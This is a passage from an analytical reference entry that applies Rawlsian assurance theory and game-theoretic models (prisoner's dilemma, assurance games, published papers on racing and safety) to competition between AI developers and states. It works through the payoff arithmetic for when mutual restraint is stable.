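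Weithman points to a third possibility, that some citizens might keep their sense of justice without knowing whether others have kept theirs. If they came to think that their fellow citizens weren't committed to justice, they might follow the principles that Rawls's parties would choose for less than ideal conditions. Their doubt would then change their duties of justice without removing them.

### Can just people assure one another?

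Much of the later debate is about whether just people can give each other assurance without relying on force. Weithman distinguishes imposed stability, which depends on something like Hobbes's sovereign, from inherent stability, in which just institutions generate their own support. He argues that Rawls wanted inherent stability.

Weithman illustrates this with a borrowed story about two machine gunners defending a city. If both stay at their posts, each has an even chance of being captured. If only one runs, he gets home and the other has a 90% chance of dying. If both run, each has a 70% chance of being captured. Running is the dominant choice, although both would do better if both stayed than if both ran. Their commander could threaten to punish deserters, or the unit could teach its soldiers a code of honour. They might then come to see a life of honour as good for them, at least when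 their comrades live by it too.

Rawls's early argument about justice was like the second approach. He tried to show that people who are firmly committed to justice live better by their own standards, provided that others are too. The choice is then between kinds of life, and committed people don't recalculate each time they could gain by cheating.

Rawls later became dissatisfied with this argument. Free institutions encourage people to think for themselves, so they come to hold different religions and philosophies and won't all see justice as part of a good life for the same reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he gave a larger role to public reason, which means defending one's position on basic political questions by appeal to shared political values. Weithman reads public reason partly as a way of giving assurance. Citizens may argue from their religion, but if this makes others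 doubt their commitment to shared principles, they should show that those principles also support their position.

People can say the right things without meaning them. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem*, an article in *Episteme*, argues that public reason leaves enough questions open for citizens to defend policies that suit their private interests. If so, a respectable public argument is weak evidence that the person giving it is committed to justice.

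Theories of public reason test whether an institution is justified by asking whether reasonable people would endorse it. Gaus (2011), in *A Tale of Two Sets*, points out that these theories assume such people set aside any reasons they have to ignore their sense of justice. Actual people have such reasons, so an institution can pass the test and still tempt many people to cheat. This matters for assurance because each citizen needs to know what the others will do when they consider all their reasons, including the selfish ones.

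Building on Weithman's reading, *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier 2013) models Rawls's problem as an assurance game. Two citizens who both act justly get 4 each, one who acts justly alone gets 2, and one who follows private interests gets 3 whatever the other does. Acting justly therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the other citizen is more than one-half likely to do the same, which is also the threshold for Rousseau's hunters. Thrasher and Vallier argue that public discussion can sustain this much confidence only if citizens share more knowledge, beliefs and goals than people in a free society do. Otherwise, trust can break down in a cascade.

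In an invented example of a cascade, ten citizens all have a sense of justice but need different amounts of assurance. The first and second will comply only if all nine others do, the third only if at least eight do, the fourth only if at least seven do, and so on to the tenth, who needs just one. All ten can comply indefinitely. But if the first wrongly suspects someone of not complying and stops, the second stops too. The third then has only seven others complying and also stops, and this continues until nobody complies.

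Thrasher and Vallier's remedy is a choreographer, their term for a social mechanism that coordinates people's behaviour even if they disagree about the reasons for it. A traffic light coordinates drivers without their having to discuss their values. Weithman (2023), in *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism*, has since proposed a weaker concept of equilibrium for Rawls's purposes. The critics seem right that public argument alone can't provide assurance, at least among people who have much to lose by trusting the wrong person.

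### Developers without a common government

Rawls has in mind citizens who live under one government and a largely just scheme that most of them already follow. The leading American labs are partly in this position, because they are subject to the same legislature and courts, which could impose one rule on them all and punish any lab that broke it. Section 38 applies to them with little change, because even if every lab wanted to slow down, an enforced rule would help each trust the others to do so. But no government has this authority over both an American and a Chinese developer. Rawls's closest example to this case is the disarmament agreement, where he describes the problem but offers no solution.

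Developers also start from a worse position than Rawls's citizens. Weithman's answer to the assurance problem doesn't help developers already racing, because they would have to change course together.

It is also unclear whose sense of justice would provide the assurance. Rawls traces the sense of justice to ties of affection and trust between people who see that others wish them well. A company doesn't develop one this way, and its board can replace a chief executive whose scruples become expensive. The leaders of a few labs may know each other better than citizens of a large country do, which should help them judge each other's character, but any trust between them could end when one of them leaves. Their public statements may not help much, since a lab can defend either racing or restraint as safer, and its rivals can't easily tell whether the argument is sincere.

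The natural duty of justice applies across borders. Rawls says that natural duties hold between people whatever their institutional ties, and that the law of nations aims partly to make states recognise them. Where no just scheme of restraint exists, developers still have a duty to help create one if the burden on them is reasonable. A developer can support a common rule, accept inspection or promise to slow down if named rivals do, and it may lose little if these efforts fail. It could lose far more by restraining itself alone in the hope that others will follow. So the duty most clearly requires a developer to help build assurance, and it requires restraint without assurance only if the developer would lose fairly little by it.

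Rawls's natural duty of justice is to support just arrangements, and a freeze that kept today's leader permanently ahead might not be just. Rawls also recognises other natural duties, including a duty not to harm or injure others, which he states without any proviso about cost. If racing itself puts people in serious danger, a developer can't excuse it just by pointing out how much it would lose by holding back.

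## Why do many analysts call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who doubt that developers will ever slow down often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff from racing (T) than from holding back (R), even if it is certain that its rivals will hold back.

### Why racing might always pay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the mental work people do, and many analysts expect whoever builds it first to gain a lasting economic and military lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes this line and replies to it. If Aschenbrenner is right, racing stays attractive even when a rival holds back, because the lead is then easier to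 win.

A developer also bears only part of the harm it risks. If it cuts corners and causes a disaster, its rivals and the public suffer too, but if it succeeds, it keeps most of the gain. It may therefore take risks it would refuse if it had to count everyone's losses.

Restraint is also hard to verify. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work alike, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. A developer that expects to race undetected can hope to get ahead while its rivals keep holding back.

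Many developers also believe that they are more careful than their rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, attributes this belief to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A developer who believes this sees winning the race as a way to protect everyone, and so has a moral reason to race as well as a financial one.

Some analysts make the strict claim about China in particular. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China correctly sees that it gains by speeding up while everyone else slows down, because it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them (NIPP, 2026). Others attribute the claim to supporters of racing in general. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call it a central tenet of the case for racing, which they reject.

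### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of how competition can erode safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

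A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and all have chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, they choose complete safety.

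When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80%. If e is halved to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

The strict claim holds in the two-team example with full enmity. If both teams are completely safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. Either could raise this to about 0.54 by lowering its safety to about 0.82 while the other stayed at 1. The other team then has reason to cut its own safety, and once both are down to one half, each expects only 0.25. However, the temptation is to make small cuts. A team that dropped straight to one half against a completely safe rival would expect only 0.44, less than the 0.5 it started with.

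Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the same example, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability or if everyone's capability is public. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, revised this finding. Teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut more corners if they learn they are close.

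In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of developers who copy whichever approach does better. Those who skip safety precautions work faster, but risk losing everything they have earned in a setback. When a very large prize is within reach, private and collective interests conflict only in a middle range of risk. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, that range is a 33% to 78% probability of a setback. Below it, everyone does better by skipping precautions, and above it, safe development spreads without regulation.

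Only part of the range is strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the prize is worth 1 for each round of work a safe developer needs to reach it, and developers who finish together split it. Two safe developers then get 0.5 each per round. A developer that is unsafe while its rival is safe expects 1.5 times the probability of avoiding a setback. At a 60% risk of a setback, that is 0.6, so racing alone beats mutual restraint. At 70%, it is 0.45, so a developer facing a safe rival does better to be safe, and the game is an assurance game. Unsafe development still spreads at 70% because it is risk-dominant.

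### When the prize outweighs the danger

The research organisation RAND has published two game-theoretic papers on the race between the United States and China. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and that country gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

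The four payoffs are then:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, so racing alone beats mutual restraint only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If c is greater, the countries are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which with these payoffs is an assurance game.

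For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of 8, or 2.

| Shared cost c | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game |

The paper's title fits only one of these cases. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the size of the prize or the danger, so they don't establish which case the United States and China are in. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025), the newsletter item that announced the study, was more careful than the title and said that a prisoner's dilemma "could" play out.

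The model assumes that acceleration is equally dangerous whether one country does it or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this simplification among the model's limitations, and it works against the strict claim. If one country racing ahead is less dangerous than two racing each other, T should be higher and more cases would be prisoner's dilemmas.

In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI, which ends the game. Until then, they earn returns from lesser advances in AI. Abraham and colleagues test the Trigger strategy, in which once either country accelerates, both accelerate in every later round.

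In the table's prisoner's dilemma, each country might earn 1 a round while both hold back, 0.5 while both accelerate and 2 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, their formula gives a gain from cheating of 1.55 and a loss of 5.5, so restraint can last. If the chance is 50%, the gain is 1.75 and the loss 1.5, and restraint breaks down. The model keeps this chance constant, but in reality it may rise as the technology advances, in which case two countries could hold back for years and then start racing when AGI looked close.

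*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then extends the model with possible "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, with repeated play, and with the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each of these makes the rivalry worse. Only the last extension, which adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, could create the conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

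Repetition can therefore help in one RAND model and does harm in the other, so rivals may not learn restraint just by meeting repeatedly. Root's opening result also supports the strict claim less than it may seem to. A country can race without sabotaging anyone, so racing against a restrained rival might not benefit it, even though sabotage does in Root's game.

### When the rival won't stop

Tan makes the most forceful formal argument for racing. In Tan's model, two states each decide when to deploy AGI. In the simplest version, the first to deploy pays the investment cost and takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe. If it isn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

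Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each state, and the AGI has a 60% chance of being safe. A state that deploys can expect 60 from the prize, minus 80 for the danger and 10 for the investment, which comes to −30. A state that waits while its rival deploys gets no prize but faces the same danger, so it can expect −80. Deploying is therefore better than waiting by 50, even though it loses on average. The danger doesn't affect this difference because it is the same in both cases, and that would still be true if the catastrophe were ten times worse. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

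If each state instead thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, waiting looks worse, at −120, and deploying is better by 90. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. So the people most afraid of AGI may have the strongest reason to build it first, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

These comparisons all assume that somebody will deploy. If nobody did, there would be no prize and no catastrophe, and each state would get 0, which is better than −30. With these numbers, a state would rather hold back if it were sure its rival would too, as in an assurance game. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given and contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues, who model a choice made before the race begins. He also expects that a leading state would put safety first if it could verify that its rival would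 be unable to deploy for a long time. The cancelling out is a strong argument that P exceeds S, but it doesn't show that T exceeds R.

The saviour premium disappears if the rival stops, because there is no longer a less careful project to beat. But if the rival only slows down, it might still finish first, so a developer that trusts its own safety work more has a reason to stay ahead. This argument is probably a safety-minded developer's best defence of the strict claim, though the developer has to weigh the rival's carelessness against the extra danger of its own haste.

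### The cost of slowing alone

Many people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma use the term loosely. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development. It called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", on the grounds that a shared slowdown might make AI safer, while a lab or country that slowed down alone would risk "commercial, strategic and technological defeat".

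The first of these grounds is that R is above P, and the second is that P is above S. Both are true in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios's description may still be right, but to show that it is, Axios would also have had to explain why a lab would speed up after its rivals had slowed down.

In the table from Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates loses 2 in both rows. The rival's acceleration already imposes the shared cost on both countries, so that cost makes no difference to the loss. Abraham and colleagues can therefore write that, in every game they analyse, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

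Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, makes a similar argument about secret projects. Ash says that if the other side builds a well-aligned AGI in secret, the side that held back has lost for good and can't retaliate. That is a reason to think S is very low, and so to demand a great deal of confidence that the other side will hold back before doing the same. But S doesn't affect whether T exceeds R, so, as the forum post points out, however bad it would be to lose the race, this can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

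### What racing alone must be worth

A defender of the strict claim has to compare two situations in which the rivals hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes close to making this comparison for companies. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all three have at stake.

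In Gan's main example, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. But each lab counts only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself, and going faster improves its chance at the prize. It would therefore go faster than the common pace even if the others kept to it, as the strict claim requires.

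Gan, however, assumes the speed of the race rather than deriving it from evidence about the prize. He supposes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strongly the contest must reward speed for them to choose this. At that pace, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for other labs' losses would lead a lab to turn down a reduction of at most 0.0075, so the hope of beating rivals has to explain the rest. Applying the model to real labs would require evidence that the contest rewards speed that strongly.

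The gain from racing alone is also easy to overestimate. Under mutual restraint, a developer keeps its existing business and its ordinary chance of coming first, so the gain is only the improvement on that position, not the whole difference between winning and losing. In the RAND example, winning is worth 8 more than losing, but racing against a restrained rival gains only 2 before counting the danger. If the developer thinks a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, racing alone is worthwhile only if it adds less than two percentage points to the risk. If it added ten points, the gap between first and second place would have to be more than five times as large for racing alone to be worthwhile.

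How long the advantage lasts matters too. If rivals notice and start racing again, the developer gets T only briefly and P from then on. A company can hardly profit from a better model without releasing it, and the release shows rivals that it has pulled ahead. A state project could stay secret for longer, and a short lead might be enough if it were decisive, but the defender would have to argue for both claims.

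The strict claim is most plausible for people who think the danger is small. Similarly, in the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, while a higher hazard favours a slower pace. A developer that calls the race dangerous can still claim to be in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if it thinks getting ahead of restrained rivals is worth more to it than the danger this would add.

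## What would turn the AI race into an assurance game?

The race becomes an assurance game if racing alone is dangerous enough. That threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much better it is to win than to lose. The small model below quantifies this threshold. It is this reference's own simplification, though its main quantities also appear in published models.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

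Two equally capable developers each choose between restraint and racing, and one of them wins by building the decisive system first. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1 and as much as the winner when W is 0. Developers that make the same choice each win half the time, and a racer always beats a restrainer. If either developer races, a catastrophe occurs with probability r and harms each of them by C. If both restrain, the winner's system is safe.

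The four payoffs are then:

- R = 1 − W/2
- T = (1 − r) − rC
- P = (1 − r)(1 − W/2) − rC
- S = (1 − r)(1 − W) − rC

As long as winning matters at all, P is above S by (1 − r)W/2, so a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. R is always above P, so both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Everything therefore depends on whether T is above R. Racing alone raises a developer's chance of winning from one half to certainty, which is worth W/2. It also creates a probability r of ending up with a loss of C instead of a win worth 1. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when r(1 + C) is greater than W/2, which means

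C > W/(2r) − 1

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 2.33 and in an assurance game if it is above. The last column gives the assurance threshold from the formula in the first section.

| C | R | T | P | S | Game | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.275 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
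| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.325 | −0.75 | Assurance game | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.5 | −2.15 | −2.575 | −3.00 | Assurance game | 0.14 |

At C = 2.5, just past the boundary, a developer would still have to be 94% sure that its rival will hold back. At C = 20 it would have to be only 14% sure, because it would now lose far more by racing against a restrained rival, but no more than before by holding back against a racer.

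In the middle row, each developer expects to lose 0.325 if both race but would lose 0.75 by holding back alone, as in Tan's "suicide region". *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar situation in a model where competing firms race once the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same boundary in different units. In its model, neither side gains or loses if neither builds superintelligence, winning is as good as losing is bad, and a catastrophe is k times as bad as losing. The game becomes an assurance game when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(k + 1), which is 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. Hunter Ash had written that only a probability "well north of 50%" would make mutual restraint workable. The post replies that the threshold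 is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, which few people would say about human extinction.

In the worked model, k = 9 corresponds to C = 4. At exactly 10%, though, each side would have to be certain that the other would hold back. At 11% it would have to be about 90% sure, and at 20% about 44% sure. The post claims only that an agreement is feasible in game-theoretic terms, and says that verification and assurance are the hard part.

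A reader commented under the post that building superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The worked model leaves out this reason to hurry, because it assumes that mutual restraint still ends in a safe win for somebody and that nobody minds waiting. If the developers valued that outcome at 80% of its worth because it came later, R would fall to 0.4 and the boundary would rise from 2.33 to 3. If restraint meant that nobody ever built the system, and each developer valued this at 0, the boundary would be 5.67. People who call for a long or permanent halt therefore need to assume a greater danger than people who want a slower pace.

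### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The worked model follows Abraham and colleagues in assuming that one racer is as dangerous as two, so a developer that holds back alone does not reduce the danger. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) shows how much depends on this assumption. The paper considers two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Starting the process gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players.

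If the damage from the two processes adds up, a player who starts its own process gains 1 and loses r, whatever the other does. With r at 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With r at 3/2, starting hurts a player more than it helps, so restraint is dominant. An assurance game never arises. But if two processes are no more dangerous than one, r = 3/2 produces an assurance game, or stag hunt, because a player whose rival has already started can gain the benefit of starting too at no extra risk.

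Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the duplex is flammable, one neighbour's candle will burn it all down, so the other might as well light some too. Yet it would be odd for both to light candles, since leaving them unlit seems the natural starting point. Conitzer's best explanation is that they formed the habit when they could safely light tiny candles, and now the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect one another to press ahead because doing so used to be much less dangerous.

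Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. In the worked model, that could mean a 15% risk when both developers race and a lower risk when only one does, with W still equal to 1.

| Risk if only one races | Game at C = 5 | Game at C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| 10% | Assurance game | Harmony |
| 7% | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony |
| 5% | Chicken | Harmony |
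| 1% | Chicken | Chicken |

At C = 20, restraint is dominant if racing alone carries a risk between about 2.4% and 12.9%. In that range, a developer facing a racer would rather lose the race than add to the danger, and a developer facing a restrained rival would still find racing too risky. At C = 5 there is no such range. Lowering the risk of racing alone makes restraint more attractive against a racer, but it also makes racing more attractive against a restrained rival. At C = 5, as the risk falls, racing against a restrained rival becomes the better choice before restraint against a racer does. Restraint can be dominant in this version only if C is above about 5.67.

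Which case is realistic depends on where the danger comes from. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a second project built on the same methods may add little to the risk. If the danger comes mostly from accidents and haste, each extra project adds risk, and the pressure of a close race adds more.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can adjust their speed at any moment and respond to each other. At low hazards, the firms race, and both do better than if both paced, so their situation is closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. At high hazards, only pacing is an equilibrium. Unconditional racing fails there because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

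Faster safety research shifts these ranges. In the model, safety advances at a fixed fraction of the top speed of development, and firms that keep pace with it take no risk. In one set of examples, raising that fraction from one half to nine tenths lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.1. The hazard above which unconditional racing fails drops from 1 to 0.2. Pacing also becomes more profitable as safety research speeds up, so firms give up less by sticking to it.

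Safety work that only makes racing less dangerous can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked model with C at 20, cutting r from 15% to 2% does this. If the developers would have raced anyway, they are much better off, but if they would have held back, they have exchanged a safe outcome for a race with a 2% chance of catastrophe.

### Whether a bigger prize brings more danger

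Since the boundary rises with W, a large enough prize could keep the race a prisoner's dilemma even at high risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the prize and the danger must grow together. They take two assumptions from the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. One is that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect three dangers.

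Racing could also lead to war. A system that could overcome a nuclear-armed state's deterrent threatens that state's survival, so the state has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the system is finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. A project of that size would also be hard to hide. Rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but a race that close would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Rivals have more reason to attack if they can't steal the leader's work, but if they can, its lead disappears.

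Another danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be a mortal threat to its makers if they couldn't control it. The advantage would also be decisive only if the system improved too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so winning a race meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

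In the worked model, a decisive military advantage would thus raise W, r and C together. If it raised W from 0.3 to 1 and r from 5% to 15%, the boundary would move only from 2 to 2.33, and C would probably rise by more than that. The argument is persuasive against people who hold both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects the winner to gain a lasting economic lead without military dominance, since that prize could be large without giving rivals the same reason to go to war.

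Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. On that reading, a player facing a defector gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperation is dominant and the game is Harmony. That contradicts the text, in which a state does better by defecting if the other defects. If the first number is instead the column player's payoff, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. This is an assurance game with a threshold of 1/9, and it is almost certainly what Katzke and Futerman meant.

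A state would then need to be only about 11% sure of its rival's restraint, but another of their examples requires far more. In that example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, so they don't establish how much assurance states need.

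Katzke and Futerman also write that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. This is true only if T doesn't rise along with R. If a lone defector got 9 instead of 2, that gap would still be 9, but the threshold would be one half.

*Against racing to AGI* also questions the size of the prize, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a state dominate the others. A small lead may not be enough, spies could steal the model, and rivals could sabotage the project. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, might create a larger lead, but it would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control. A decisive advantage would therefore bring the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, while a smaller one would make the race less worth winning.

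Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that they attribute to supporters of racing and revise them in three steps.

| Step | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

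The last step is the easiest to dispute. It raises R because cooperating states could not only slow down but also share safety research, agree on rules and reduce the risk of war. A sceptic could accept that mutual restraint is worth 3 but deny that rivals would ever achieve these other benefits.

The argument may not need that step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the danger of racing only from the outcome in which both states race, although a lone racer would run many of the same risks and expose its rival to them. If we also subtract 1 from both T and S for this danger, the first two revisions leave R at 3, T at 2, P at 1 and S at −1, which is already an assurance game. They ask readers to rely mainly on the order of the numbers, so the table supports a claim about the kind of game but not about the threshold.

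They also point out that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Racing can convince the rival that restraint is hopeless, and so start the race it was meant to win. In the worked model with C at 5, a developer that is 50% sure of its rival's restraint should race, since the threshold is 52%. But if racing would cut that probability to 30%, the developer would expect −0.20 from racing and −0.13 from restraint, so it should hold back. This matters only if the rival can see the choice in time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race regardless.

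### When one developer is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the developers are equal. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine which choice is better:

- the capability gap, which is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard
- the winner's advantage, W
- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
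- technological uncertainty, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead or who is racing

A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is safe. If a racing state wins, everyone faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the states are equal and the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, a racing state is sure to beat one that pauses, and the boundary between racing and mutual restraint is the same as in the worked model.

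Roussel and colleagues identify four outcomes, which they call worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma, but isn't limited to it.
- **Trust:** mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give exact boundaries. With W at 1 and the lowest uncertainty they plot, equal states are in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, in Trust from there up to about 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret this as the effect of doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, however, somebody always wins, so the extra uncertainty instead makes racing a less reliable way to get ahead.

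Subversion appears when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and it considers that worth the danger. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, even though its own chance of winning falls to 62%, because pausing makes catastrophe less likely. The overall risk would be 15% if both raced, but it is under 6% if only the laggard races, since only a victory by the laggard could then cause a catastrophe.

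With these settings, a lead of that size rules out the Trust world. As C rises, the game changes from Preemption to Subversion at about 1.35, and from Subversion to Safe Harmony at about 3.6. Trust exists only if the frontrunner's chance of winning is below about 79%. Making the danger more serious therefore doesn't always produce an assurance game. If one side is well ahead, it may first produce a game in which only one side races.

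The 15% figure is less certain than these boundaries suggest. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of that magnitude, and an earlier group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These results are compatible with 15%, but also with 5% or 25%. With W at 1, the worked model's boundary is 9 if the risk is 5% and 1 if the risk is 25%. The surveys also covered AI in general, not how much riskier it is to race than to pause.

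Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. A third, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Anyone can check the algebra. The institute affiliation matters more for the paper's argument that the world is moving towards a moratorium, because some of the evidence comes from the institute's own open letter and polling.

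### When developers disagree about the danger

Developers act on what they believe the risk to be, which may be wrong, and this is the most serious objection to everything above. Two developers in the same race can have different beliefs about r and C, and so face different games.

Suppose both developers put C at 20 and W at 1, but one, the believer, thinks a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the other, the sceptic, thinks 2%. The believer is in an assurance game with a threshold of 14%. For the sceptic, R is 0.5, T is 0.58, P is 0.09 and S is −0.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma, so the sceptic will race whatever the believer does. If the believer knows this, it will race too, despite its low threshold, because its own concern about catastrophe gives it no reason to expect restraint from the sceptic.

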